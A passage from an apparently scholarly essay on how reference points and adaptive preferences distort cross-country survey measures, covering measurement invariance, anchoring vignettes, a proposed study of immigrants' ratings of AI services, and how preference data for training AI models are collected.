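Medical tests provide a more direct check. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared what people said about their health with their own diagnostic test results, and found that self-reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. This supports Sen's claim that people overlook illness, but not necessarily that poor people overlook more of it. If they do, they should report less illness than rich people, which is why *Are Self-Reports of Health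 and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) treats the difference between social groups as a useful test. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (Jyani, Prinja and colleagues, 2023) cites Indian surveys in which the rich report more illness, but also more recent evidence that the poor report more.

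Jyani and colleagues also tested whether people value the same health problems differently. They asked 2,311 adults in five Indian states to imagine living for ten years with specified problems and say how many years in perfect health would be equally good. Someone who answers "seven" values that state of health at 0.7. If rich people had stricter standards, they should give lower values. The values differed significantly by age, religion and state of residence, but not by wealth. The researchers conclude that Sen's idea does not explain inequalities in reported illness.

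This goes too far, because nobody can overlook an illness that an interviewer has just described to them. The experiment is evidence against a difference in *r* between rich and poor, but it doesn't test whether poor people are less likely to notice their own illnesses, which is the more important part of Sen's explanation.

Sen accepts that people have privileged knowledge of their own sensations, so their self-reports are good evidence of how much something hurts but much worse evidence of whether they have a disease. He can show that self-reports of illness mislead because he can compare them with life expectancy. Some beliefs about AI can be checked in a similar way. For example, auditors can show that the public is mistaken about *x* by counting how many benefit claims a system decides wrongly. But there is no such check for standards, so an audit can't show that the public expects too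 little.

### Preferences adjusted to poor options

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people can expect too little. They call preferences that people have adjusted to poor options *adaptive preferences*, a term from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which is named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster criticizes the form of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. This view implies that keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, because the fox doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because it couldn't have them, so its preference is a poor justification for keeping them out of reach.

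Elster faults the way the preference forms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains, the fox unconsciously turns away from the grapes to avoid the discomfort of wanting something it can't have. This differs from learning, as when someone tries grapes and dislikes them.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more worried about the consequences for people in need. Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes Sen's remark that someone hungry, homeless and ill can still be happy after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". A government that went by satisfaction alone would overlook this person and might help a better-off person who complains more. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, describes Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband beat her. Vasanti found the abuse painful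 but saw it as part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum therefore judges people's situation by a list of capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be. If injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit keeps people from wanting something on the list, she does not accept their preference as a reason for them to go without it.

One reply is that adjusting to circumstances is often reasonable. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic and takes up wheelchair aerobics has adapted to having fewer options, and it would be strange to call the new hobby irrational. Most people also choose among careers they have some chance of entering. If a preference stopped counting whenever the available options had influenced it, few preferences would count.

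Defenders of adaptive preferences therefore propose testing instead whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. The wheelchair athlete would pass, but someone who realises that they dismissed university only because nobody in their family had gone might not. But the circumstances that shaped the preference can also influence the reflection. Vasanti might think carefully about her marriage and still conclude that women have to put up with violence. A stricter test could require full knowledge of the alternatives, though hardly anyone would pass it.

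Serene Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but rejects Elster's claim that they are irrational. According to a review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines them as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that people might give up after scrutinising them and experiencing better conditions.

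Khader warns that outsiders often see such preferences where there are none. They may think that people want what they have only chosen as the best available option, or mistake an unfamiliar way of life for deprivation. They may also misread a trade-off. In one of Khader's examples, a woman risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could cost her income and her physical safety. She doesn't prefer unprotected sex, and she needs better options rather than someone to teach her to value her health.

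Khader also objects to describing people with adaptive preferences as lacking autonomy, because this locates the problem in them and not in their deprivation. The reviewer replies that the description could be true even if it is disrespectful or unhelpful. That is correct, but an analyst of survey data only has to decide whether someone's answer counts, without settling what autonomy is. The charge of disrespect applies directly to that decision. Discounting poor people's answers would also further reduce the influence of groups that many datasets already underrepresent.

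According to *Adaptation and illness severity*, non-disabled people tend to imagine that life with a disability is miserable, but disabled people report being about as happy as everyone else. One reason seems to be that healthy people underestimate how well others adapt. An analyst who discounted disabled people's answers because they reflect adaptation might therefore replace accurate reports with a less accurate guess.

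Health agencies must take a position on this question when they decide which treatments to pay for. Many of them use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year of perfect health counts as 1 and a year in worse health counts as less, and someone has to judge how much less. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues' *Whom should we ask?* (2020) reviews the arguments in 82 articles for asking patients or the public, and both sides cite adaptation. Some writers say that patients know best what their condition is like, and that the public ignores how people adapt. Others say that adaptation distorts patients' answers, or that taxpayers should decide because they pay. NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales, recommends using the general public's values, while its Swedish counterpart, TLV, prefers those of people who have the condition.

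Patients' adaptation to a condition can hurt or help them, depending on the decision. Suppose that patients who have adapted value a year with the condition at 0.8 of a year in full health, while the public values it at 0.5. A cure whose benefit lasts ten years gains 2 QALYs by the patients' values and 5 by the public's. An agency that pays a fixed price per QALY would pay two and a half times as much for the cure if it used the public's values, and might not fund it if it used the patients'. A treatment that keeps patients alive for ten more years without curing them gains 8 QALYs by the patients' values and only 5 by the public's, so the agency would pay more for it if it used the patients' values.

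It is also unclear how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns describes a British study by Tania Burchardt, who found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds stayed in full-time education, even among those who were able to. But Robeyns quotes David Clark, who concluded that the evidence from development studies gives "only limited support" to the idea. Khader wants aid workers to talk to people before deciding their preferences are adaptive, which is impossible in a survey of 40,000 people. Analysts of large datasets can check whether aspirations differ by class, caste or gender, but Robeyns notes that this won't always let them remove the effect of unjust conditions from the data.

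### When expectations are high

Standards can also rise. Sawatzky and colleagues describe patients who can walk again after a knee replacement and then expect more of their health, which may hide part of the improvement. In the model with *w* = 0.5, suppose a patient's perceived health rises from 3 to 8 after surgery while the reference level rises from 3 to 7. The patient's judgement rises from 1.5 to 4.5. It would have reached 6.5 if the reference level had stayed at 3, so a before-and-after comparison would miss two fifths of the benefit.

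Good public services may likewise lead people to judge AI harshly, although nobody has shown this. If analysts discount the contentment of people who are used to bad services, it seems they should also discount the discontent of people who are used to good ones, but that depends on their reason for discounting.

If a reference point counts as an error because circumstances influenced the person's standard, the same reasoning applies whether people are used to a reliable benefit office or a corrupt one, since both influence expectations equally. But circumstances influence everyone's standards, so this reason would disqualify every answer in the survey.

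If the reason is lack of knowledge, the answer is less clear, because each public knows only part of the range of service. People in a well-served country know what a good office can achieve, just as Keralites know more about illness, so their criticism may be better informed. They may also take honest officials for granted and underestimate how much a mediocre but incorruptible system would be worth elsewhere.

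If the reason for discounting an opinion is harm, which matters most to Nussbaum and Khader, it applies more to low expectations than to high ones. Low expectations make it easier for a government to leave a bad office as it is, whereas high expectations don't usually prevent anyone from living well. They can do so indirectly, for example if a demanding region wins money that a poorly served region needs more, but the government could correct that by distributing money differently, without discounting anyone's opinion.

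So it can be right to give less weight to low expectations when deciding whom to help. But analysts comparing average opinions should treat high and low expectations alike. An analyst who adjusts only the answers from the badly served country is treating the other country's standard as correct, and may not notice this if they live in a well-served country.

### Should an AI system decide benefit claims?

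The chatbot in the earlier example only handled benefit claims. Suppose pollsters now ask in two countries whether an AI system should decide them. In country A, officials expect bribes and decide 60 of every 100 claims correctly. In country B, officials are reliable and decide 95 correctly. Both publics know this, and both expect an AI system to get 85 right. Most people in A say yes, and most in B say no. The numbers are invented to illustrate how many different things the same pair of answers could mean.

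In this example, both publics expect the same performance from AI, but a newspaper would probably report, wrongly, that people in A trust it more. If people in A did have a higher opinion of AI, they should also rate it higher for tasks that don't involve officials, such as translating a letter.

The answers could instead reflect what people think of their local officials. Pollsters could check this by asking people in A what they would want if officials were honest, and people in B what they would want if officials took bribes. If the answers switch, opinions of the officials explain the difference. People may find it hard to imagine a different government, though, so an actual reform in A would be a better test.

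If the answers do switch, the two publics may also share a value. Everyone in the example wants whichever option decides more claims correctly, so people in A say yes and people in B say no. But the analyst shouldn't assume that the value is shared. Some people in B might reject the AI system even if their officials were corrupt, because they think a human should answer for a decision about someone's livelihood. They would then differ from people in A in their values as well as their officials.

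The yes in A shows only that people prefer the AI system to corrupt officials. Honest officials were not an option, so the answer does not show that people prefer the system to them. A minister who cited the poll as a reason not to reform would be making the mistake Khader describes, treating the best available option as what people really want. Discounting the answer as adaptive would not help either, since people in A are right that the system would decide more claims correctly than their officials do.

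Whether to keep the reference point depends on the purpose. Someone describing public opinion should keep it, because most people in A do want the AI system, but should also report what people are comparing it with. Someone predicting adoption should keep it too, because people choose between the options they have. But the prediction holds only while the alternative stays the same. If A's officials became as reliable as B's, support for AI could fall sharply without anyone changing their mind about AI.

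The number of correct decisions matters more for welfare than the poll does. The AI system would get 25 more decisions per 100 right in A and 10 fewer in B. Satisfaction after its introduction could be misleading, because a system that decides 70 of every 100 claims correctly might delight people in A but would outrage people in B. Satisfaction is still worth reporting, since how people feel about a service is part of their welfare, but it should appear next to the error rate.

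The case for removing the reference point is clearest when a developer is writing rules for an AI model. If the developer copied the answers, the model would recommend automated decisions to people in A and advise against them in B, even after A had reformed its offices. A better rule would tell the model to find out how good the local office is and then favour whichever option decides claims more accurately. The quality of the officials would then be a fact for the model to check rather than part of the value. This works only if follow-up questions show that both publics accept the rule. If they don't, the rule is the developer's own, and the developer should report the disagreement instead of obscuring it by calling the rule fair.

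All this assumes that the analyst can separate a judgement shift from a reporting shift, which requires evidence beyond the answers. When the two can't be separated, it is safer to publish the results with and without the correction.

| Purpose | Reporting shift | Judgement shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe opinion | Remove | Keep, and report what people compare AI with |
| Predict adoption | Remove | Keep, and update the prediction when the alternative changes |
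| Measure welfare | Remove | Report next to an outside measure, such as the error rate |
| Set rules for a model | Remove | Remove if people share the underlying value; otherwise report the disagreement |

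## Testing and correcting for different reference points

Researchers need more than one answer from each person to tell differences in opinion from differences in how people use the answer options. They usually ask several questions about the same attitude and check whether the answers are related to each other in the same way in every country.

### Measurement invariance

This check is the test of measurement invariance that Voicu and Tufiş applied to their questions about political trust. It starts from a model of how a person responds to one statement:

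answer = τ + λ · η + *e*

Here η is the person's attitude, for instance how favourably they see AI. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero, so a statement that people readily agree with has a high τ. The last term, *e*, covers everything else, such as a misread word.

Researchers fit this model to all countries at once and add restrictions one at a time.

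| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same structure (configural) | Which statements measure which attitude | Nothing numerical yet |
| Same loadings (metric) | λ for each statement | Correlations with other variables |
| Same intercepts (scalar) | τ for each statement as well | Averages |

If a restriction makes the model fit much worse, the questionnaire fails at that level. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. By convention, a drop in CFI of more than 0.01 counts as a failure.

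Many questionnaires fail at the third level. Menold, Biddle and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, mention failures in the European Social Survey and the ISSP. They also mention a meta-analysis in which no personality questionnaire had equal intercepts across ethnic groups.

One scale of attitudes to AI has also failed the test for equal intercepts. In *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale* (2025), Talik, Talik and Grassini tested the four-statement AIAS-4 on 511 people in Poland, 230 in Britain and 300 in the United States. The structure was the same in all three countries, and so were the loadings, except for the statement that AI is positive for humanity. When the researchers also required equal intercepts, the CFI fell by 0.025, and they advise against comparing the three countries' attitudes.

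| Statement (1 = disagree, 10 = agree) | Poland | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
| AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |

Across all four statements, Poles average 5.46 and Britons 5.48. Without the statement about future use, Poles average 5.33 and Britons 5.24. These differences are tiny, but the order of the two countries depends on which statements the scale includes. Americans score highest on every statement, but their lead over Poles is 1.31 points for future use and about half a point for the others.

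Talik and colleagues recommend leaving out the statement about humanity in cross-country research. That would deal with the unequal loadings, but judging by the averages, the statement about future use seems to contribute more to the unequal intercepts.

Reference points might partly explain this. "AI will improve my life" invites a comparison with one's current life, while a prediction about using AI does not. If Britons and Americans have higher standards than Poles, they should expect to use AI more than their hopes for it would suggest, and they do. But they may also expect to use AI because their employers will require it. The samples also differ in age, with the Poles seven to eight years older on average.

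### Why a uniform shift passes the test

*Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, by Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, reports the opposite result for a scale of people's confidence that they can learn to use AI. The study gave nearly 13,800 adults in 12 countries five statements that all begin with "I'm confident in my ability to". Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by 0.001, and requiring equal intercepts lowered it by another 0.009, so the scale just passed. A second measure of fit met only a relaxed standard.

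On this scale, which runs from 5 to 35, the average was 19.3 in Japan and 28.7 in Brazil. Brazilians may not really be much more confident than Japanese people, even though the scale passed at all three levels. As with immigrants' ratings of parliament, government and parties, a shift that affects all the answers alike could produce the same result.

Suppose that people in three countries have the same attitude, η = 5, and respond to three statements whose loadings are all 1 and whose intercepts are 1, 0 and −1. In country A, no reference point affects the answers. In country B, a strict standard lowers every answer by 1.5. In country C, it lowers only the answer to the first statement.

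| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Attitude the model estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Country B | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Country C | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | None that fits all three answers |

Country C fails the test because, with the same intercepts, no single attitude explains its answers. Country B passes because its answers are exactly what people with an attitude of 3.5 would give in country A. The test cannot distinguish a strict standard from a less favourable attitude.

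When loadings differ, a shift passes the test only if it changes each answer in proportion to that statement's loading. A judgement shift that affects the whole attitude always does this, because when the reference point changes η to η − *w* · *r*, each answer falls by λ · *w* · *r*. A reporting shift that lowers every answer by the same amount passes if the loadings are equal, and may pass if they are nearly equal.

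Tests of the confidence scale are especially likely to miss a shift of this kind because the scale's statements are so similar. Correlations between them ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, so a stricter idea of what "confident" means would probably lower all five answers together. A scale with more varied statements would be less likely to pass the tests but would reveal more. Better still, researchers could give people in Japan and Brazil the same unfamiliar AI tool and measure how quickly they learn to use it. The samples also need attention, since Oksanen and colleagues report that their Brazilian respondents were more educated and had better access to technology than the general population.

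Researchers can avoid part of the problem by studying correlations within each country instead of comparing averages between countries. If a reference point lowers everyone's answers in a country by the same amount, it has no effect on correlations within that country. Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, analysed 11,259 users of AI country by country. A positive attitude to AI predicted trust in it in every country, while confidence in using AI did so only in some. But such an analysis can't show where people trust AI more, which is what most readers of international polls want to know.

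### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of a fixed case that all respondents rate, so that researchers can compare how they use the scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, introduced the method with a question about political influence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Respondents say how much say they have "in getting the government to address issues that interest" them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".
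2. They read about several invented people and rate each one's influence on the same scale. All five people in the study lack clean drinking water. At one extreme, Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to solve the problem and is likely to win. At the other, Moses cannot vote and suffers in silence.
3. The interviewer presents the descriptions in random order, if possible with names that match the respondent's culture and sex.
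4. The researchers replace each person's rating of themselves with its position among their ratings of the invented people.

Everyone rates the same cases, so if one respondent answers that Alison has "a lot of say" and another that she has "some say", the method attributes the difference to how they use the answer options.

With two vignettes, the new code runs from 1 to 5:

| Rating of one's own case | Code |
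| --- | --- |
| Below the lower vignette | 1 |
| Equal to the lower vignette | 2 |
| Between the two | 3 |
| Equal to the higher vignette | 4 |
| Above the higher vignette | 5 |

Suppose Ana gives her own case a 4 and the two vignettes a 4 and a 5, while Ben gives his own case a 3 and the vignettes a 2 and a 3.

| | Own case | Lower vignette | Higher vignette | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
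| Ana | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Ana's original rating is higher than Ben's, but her code is lower because she puts herself level with the worse-off person in the vignettes and he puts himself level with the better-off one.

King and colleagues explain the logic with a simplified formula. Suppose a person reports any true level μ as *p* + *q* · μ, where *p* and *q* describe how that person uses the scale. If we set the lower vignette at 0 and the higher one at 1, the person's ratings of them are *p* and *p* + *q*. If *y* is the rating of their own case and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the ratings of the lower and higher vignettes, then:

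μ = (*y* − *z*₁) / (*z*₂ − *z*₁)

The result is (4 − 4) / (5 − 4) = 0 for Ana and (3 − 2) / (3 − 2) = 1 for Ben. These results no longer depend on their personal *p* and *q*.

The method reversed a comparison between China and Mexico. In June 2002, 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones answered the questions. Before the correction, the Mexicans reported less political influence than the Chinese, although Mexico had recently voted its long-ruling party out of office and nothing comparable had happened in China. After the correction, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses.

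The corrected order is more plausible, but nobody can measure political influence directly to confirm it. The vignettes are also mostly about elections. King and colleagues acknowledge that the vignettes measure only one dimension of influence, and that the correction would fail if some respondents thought of personal connections instead. For example, a Chinese respondent who knows a helpful local official may have been thinking of that kind of influence when answering the original question.

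The evidence for correcting with vignettes is encouraging where an outside measure exists. Menold and colleagues cite studies in which the correction brought people's ratings of their eyesight and drinking closer to such measures. The drinking study, by van Soest and colleagues, used vignettes that gave the exact number of drinks, which leaves little room for interpretation.

### Two assumptions that often fail

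The method assumes that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level (*vignette equivalence*) and that people rate themselves by the same standard they use to rate the person in the vignette (*response consistency*).

Early studies tested the first assumption by checking whether respondents put the vignettes in the right order. This is a weak test, because two people can agree on the order and still disagree about how far apart the vignettes are. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) also used a stricter test, which fixes one vignette as a reference and checks whether the perceived distances to the others are the same in every group. It applied both tests to surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries, with five vignettes for each of eight areas of health.

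Results were poor even on the weak test. The share of respondents who ranked the vignettes as expected ranged from 44% for sleep to 70% for mobility. The strict test rejected the assumption in all eight areas. For otherwise similar respondents, the estimated distance between the mildest and the worst pain was 4.5 units in Russia and 1.3 in Mexico. These differences are not trivial, although in samples this large even trivial differences can be statistically significant.

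The wording may cause some of the problem. Four vignettes about eyesight mention reading, which means something different where many people can't read. Only 14% of Mexicans chose the answer "extreme/cannot do" for the worst pain, compared with 49% of people elsewhere, possibly because they misunderstood it as "I cannot answer this question". In a few pairs of countries, such as Ghana and South Africa for mobility, the test did not reject the assumption.

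The second assumption held up better. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues estimated people's cut-offs in two ways, from the vignettes and by comparing self-ratings with eye tests and timed walks. The two sets matched well in most of the six countries with suitable data. But Bago d'Uva and colleagues, who devised the strict test, rejected both assumptions in data from England, and *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* reports that both failed in comparisons between eight countries in Africa and Asia. Within some of those countries, mostly African ones, respondents did understand the vignettes alike.

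According to *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a detailed vignette helps respondents understand the case in the same way, but it also makes the person described less like the respondent, who may then judge that person by a different standard from the one they apply to themselves. A common remedy is to give the character the respondent's age and sex, but *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) found that this sometimes seems not to work.

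Vignettes also take time. Menold and colleagues surveyed refugees in Germany about their last visit to a doctor there. Five vignettes for each of seven questions would have added 35 questions, so each respondent received only some of the vignettes. Respondents still put about 30% of the vignettes in the wrong order. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried replacing text with pictures in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*. A statistical model by King and colleagues can also save time by estimating cut-offs from characteristics such as country, age and education, so that only part of the sample has to rate the vignettes.

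Wrongly ordered or tied ratings make the code ambiguous. Someone who gives a 3 to their own case and to both vignettes could have code 2, 3 or 4. This ambiguity affected the results of the German study, which compared 183 people who answered in English, mostly from Nigeria and Gambia, with 121 who answered in Arabic, mostly from Syria and Iraq. The original answers failed the invariance test at all three levels. When Menold and colleagues used the lowest possible codes, the structure and the loadings became equal across the two groups, and one of two analyses also supported equal intercepts. Using the highest possible codes did not improve the results.

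### What vignettes can't tell about judgement shifts

Researchers designed vignettes to correct reporting shifts. Vignettes may also remove judgement shifts, but that depends on how people read them, which we cannot tell from the ratings.

In the chatbot example, the benefit offices have quality 3 in country A and 8 in country B, and *w* is 0.5. Suppose that people in both countries also read about an invented chatbot of quality 5. They may compare it with the office they know, as they do with their own chatbot, or judge it by its quality alone.

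| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement of their own chatbot | 4.5 | 2 |
| Judgement of the invented chatbot, compared with the local office | 3.5 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |
| Judgement of the invented chatbot on its own merits | 5 | 5 |
| Difference | −0.5 | −3 |

If people compare the invented chatbot with their local office, the correction makes the two countries' scores equal and removes the whole judgement shift; otherwise the shift remains. As argued in the previous section, an analyst who wants to describe opinion should keep the shift, but can't tell from the corrected scores whether it is still there.

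The strict test of vignette equivalence can't detect a uniform shift between countries, because it compares only the distances between vignettes. If people in country B judge every invented chatbot 2.5 points lower than people in country A do, the distances are the same in both countries and the vignettes pass the test. The test for measurement invariance has the same weakness.

### Two vignettes about AI

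No published study seems to have used anchoring vignettes to compare attitudes to AI between countries. A first attempt could concern a service that people have used, such as a program that answers questions about benefits. Respondents would first rate the program they use themselves and then rate these two:

> Maria is out of work and wants to know whether she can get money from the government. She asks a computer program on her phone, which replies within a minute. It gives the right answer to 5 out of every 10 people who ask.

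> Rosa is out of work and wants to know whether she can get money from the government. She asks a computer program on her phone, which replies within a minute. It gives the right answer to 9 out of every 10 people who ask.

Each text would be followed by the question "How good is this service?", with five options from "very bad" to "very good". The two cases differ only in accuracy because the method requires them to vary on a single dimension. If Rosa's program were also faster, some respondents would give speed more weight than others would. The texts don't mention "AI", since people in different countries associate different products with the word. As Lau and Nugroho point out, a question that is clear in one country can confuse people in another.

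These vignettes have weaknesses too. Maria's question makes little sense in a country without unemployment benefits. If she gets a wrong answer, she may lose a day in one country and a month's income in another. Interviews in each country could reveal such problems before the survey. To test response consistency, researchers could measure the accuracy of a real program, let respondents use it, and check whether they rate it by the same standard as Maria's and Rosa's programs.

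The vignette could also say how good the human advisers are where Maria lives, so that respondents have less reason to think of their own. This would reduce the ambiguity about judgement shifts, but vignettes would still not suit the questions that produce most headlines. Someone who says that AI makes them more concerned than excited is reacting to an uncertain future, and it is hard to write a short story about a future that everyone would place at the same level.

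### Other corrections

Naming the comparison in the question is easy, and the experiment with Canadians and Japanese showed that it can change the results dramatically. But it doesn't necessarily make countries more comparable. If a survey asks people to compare the chatbot with their local benefit office, it encourages them to consider only the gap between the two (*w* = 1). The chatbot of quality 6 is then 3 points better than the office in A and 2 points worse than the office in B, so the difference between the countries is 5 points, twice as large as before. This wording is useful for finding out where people would welcome a replacement. To give everyone the same standard, the question would have to describe one, such as an adviser who gets eight answers out of ten right. With either wording, the results are no longer comparable with those of earlier surveys.

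Asking about concrete cases leaves less room for interpretation. Yankouskaya and colleagues' question about an AI doctor names a specific use of AI, but respondents still have to imagine the human doctor they would otherwise see. A stricter question would give the error rates of both. However, King and colleagues warn that concrete questions about big concepts often get more consistent answers (reliability) without capturing the concept any better (validity). A survey could measure exactly what people think of an AI system that reads X-rays and still reveal little about their attitude to AI in general.

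Forced choices have no rating scale, so a reporting shift can't affect them. Someone choosing between a chatbot and a human adviser doesn't need to decide what "good" means. But a judgement shift cancels only if both options have the same reference level. If people judge an AI tutor by the teachers they know and an AI doctor by the doctors they know, the difference between the two judgements includes *w* times the difference between the two reference levels. Forced choices also don't show how much people like either option, so a country where people like both the chatbot and the adviser can produce the same percentages as one where people dislike both.

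Analysts can standardise each person's answers without asking new questions. They subtract the person's average rating from each of their ratings, and often divide the results by the standard deviation of that person's ratings. Suppose one person rates a chatbot 5, the trains 4 and the post office 3, while another rates them 3, 2 and 1. After subtraction, both have scores of 1, 0 and −1. This improves the comparison if the second person is just a stricter rater, but it removes accurate information if they gave low ratings because everything works badly where they live.

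Standardising attitudes to AI has a drawback whichever questions are averaged. Averaging across many unrelated topics removes general answering habits but leaves any reference shift that affects only AI. That shift is removed if the average covers only questions about AI, but so is any real difference in how favourably people see AI. Standardised scores can still show which uses of AI a person prefers, but not whether one country likes AI more than another.

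### A direct test with immigrants

None of these corrections shows whether reference points affect attitudes to AI. A better test would ask immigrants from different countries to rate the same AI service in the same host country, along with the human service it replaces. The German refugee survey came close to this for health care, but it compared language groups and did not relate ratings to the quality of care in the countries people had left.

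Spain would be a good place for the test, because immigrants from Uruguay, Venezuela and Honduras can all use the same chatbot in Spanish. If the immigrants spoke different languages, the chatbot might work better in some languages than in others, and the quality they experienced would vary with their origin.

Each participant would bring the same benefit claim to a chatbot and to a human adviser, in random order, and rate both. The claim should be invented so that nobody's income is at stake and the researchers know the right answer. Participants would also rate the public offices they used before they emigrated and report when they left and how much they use AI. Since memories can be unreliable, the researchers should also use an outside measure of how well those offices worked at the time.

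If immigrants use the offices in the country they left as a reference point, those who left better offices should give lower ratings in Spain. The study includes the human adviser because earlier research on immigrants' trust leads us to expect the effect there. If the effect appears for the adviser but not for the chatbot, the study was able to detect it and AI is an exception.

| Ratings of the adviser by people from better-served countries | Their ratings of the chatbot | Interpretation |
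| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | Lower | Fits a reference-point effect on both |
| Lower | No different | Counts against an effect of the old offices on views of AI |
| Lower | Higher | Counts against it too; good experiences may create trust in AI instead |
| No different | No different | No sign of an effect on either |

A result in the first row could still have other causes. People from countries with poor public services might give high ratings to everything, so participants should also rate something unrelated, such as a short film. Those who left during a crisis may differ from other emigrants in many ways. The researchers should therefore also compare people who left the same country at different times, as Aksoy and colleagues did for corruption.

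The first row also fits both a judgement shift and a reporting shift. A study could distinguish them by paying participants for a correct decision on the claim and letting them either accept the chatbot's answer or spend 20 minutes getting a second opinion. If people from better-served countries ask for a second opinion more often, they probably do think less of the chatbot, because that choice doesn't depend on what they mean by "good".

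The approach in the second row has a weakness, because immigrants may compare the chatbot with Spanish advisers rather than with the officials they left behind, and all of them could then have much the same reference point. An experiment within the study could address this. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would first deal with a quick and accurate adviser, and the other half with a slow and vague one. If those who met the better adviser rate the chatbot lower, they are using a recent experience as their standard.

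A study would need about (2.8 / 0.044)² ≈ 4,050 people to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% level, an effect as small as the one Aksoy and colleagues found on trust (0.044 standard deviations). It would need more if people from the same country tend to answer alike. Menold and colleagues obtained 560 completed questionnaires across all languages, enough to detect only effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more with the same reliability.

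Kiss and Rosa-García found that people in more democratic countries accept AI less, and the same data could help explain why. All the participants now live under the same government, so if those from less democratic countries still accept AI more, their current government can't be the reason. The difference must come from something they brought with them or from who emigrates.

Before collecting the data, the researchers should state which results would count against a reference-point effect. With about 4,000 independent answers, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of roughly 0.03 standard deviations, small enough to exclude an effect as large as the one on trust. If the old offices clearly affected ratings of the adviser but, within that margin, made no difference to ratings of the chatbot, the finding about immigrants' trust would not extend to AI. If the randomly assigned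 adviser made no difference either, it would be hard to argue that people judge this kind of AI by the human service it replaces.

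## Collecting preference data for AI models meant to serve many cultures

Training data for AI models raise the same problems as survey data, but mistakes in training data change what the model tells people. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text and then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. If people in one country score every answer harshly because they are used to better services, or never see the kind of answer they would have liked, the adjusted model may serve them worse.

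### How people's answers become training data

Collection usually starts with a *prompt*, the text that a user types. The model writes several answers, and people rate them or choose the best. Some developers then train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Others use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one without using a reward model.

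Survey replies can also serve as targets. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe the aim as making a model give each answer as often as people in a chosen group do:

P_model(answer | question, group) ≈ P_human(answer | question, group)

Suppose 50% of Brazilians answer "yes" to a question, 30% "no" and 20% "not sure". A model that answers as a Brazilian should give these replies in the same proportions. A common measure of the error is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model's proportions are 60%, 30% and 10%, the error is (10 + 0 + 10) / 2 = 10 percentage points.

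### What the main datasets contain

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of AI answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) collected choices between answers in a dataset called Community Alignment. Two other datasets reuse existing surveys. GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus and colleagues, 2023) contains each country's answers to questions from the World Values Survey and Pew. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned individual people's survey replies into invented choices between AI answers.

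| Dataset | People | Format | Recorded about each person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Up to four answers to the person's own prompt, each rated on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | Age, gender, education, work, religion, ethnicity, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence, a description of their values |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States | 233,319 choices of the best of four answers, to set prompts and the person's own | Country, age, gender, education, politics, ethnicity or a substitute for it |
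| GlobalOpinionQA | National survey samples | Multiple-choice survey questions | Nothing, only the share of each answer by country |
| PLURAL | 100 survey respondents in each of 20 countries | About 500,000 invented choices between two answers | Sex, age, education and other background, with the person's survey replies |

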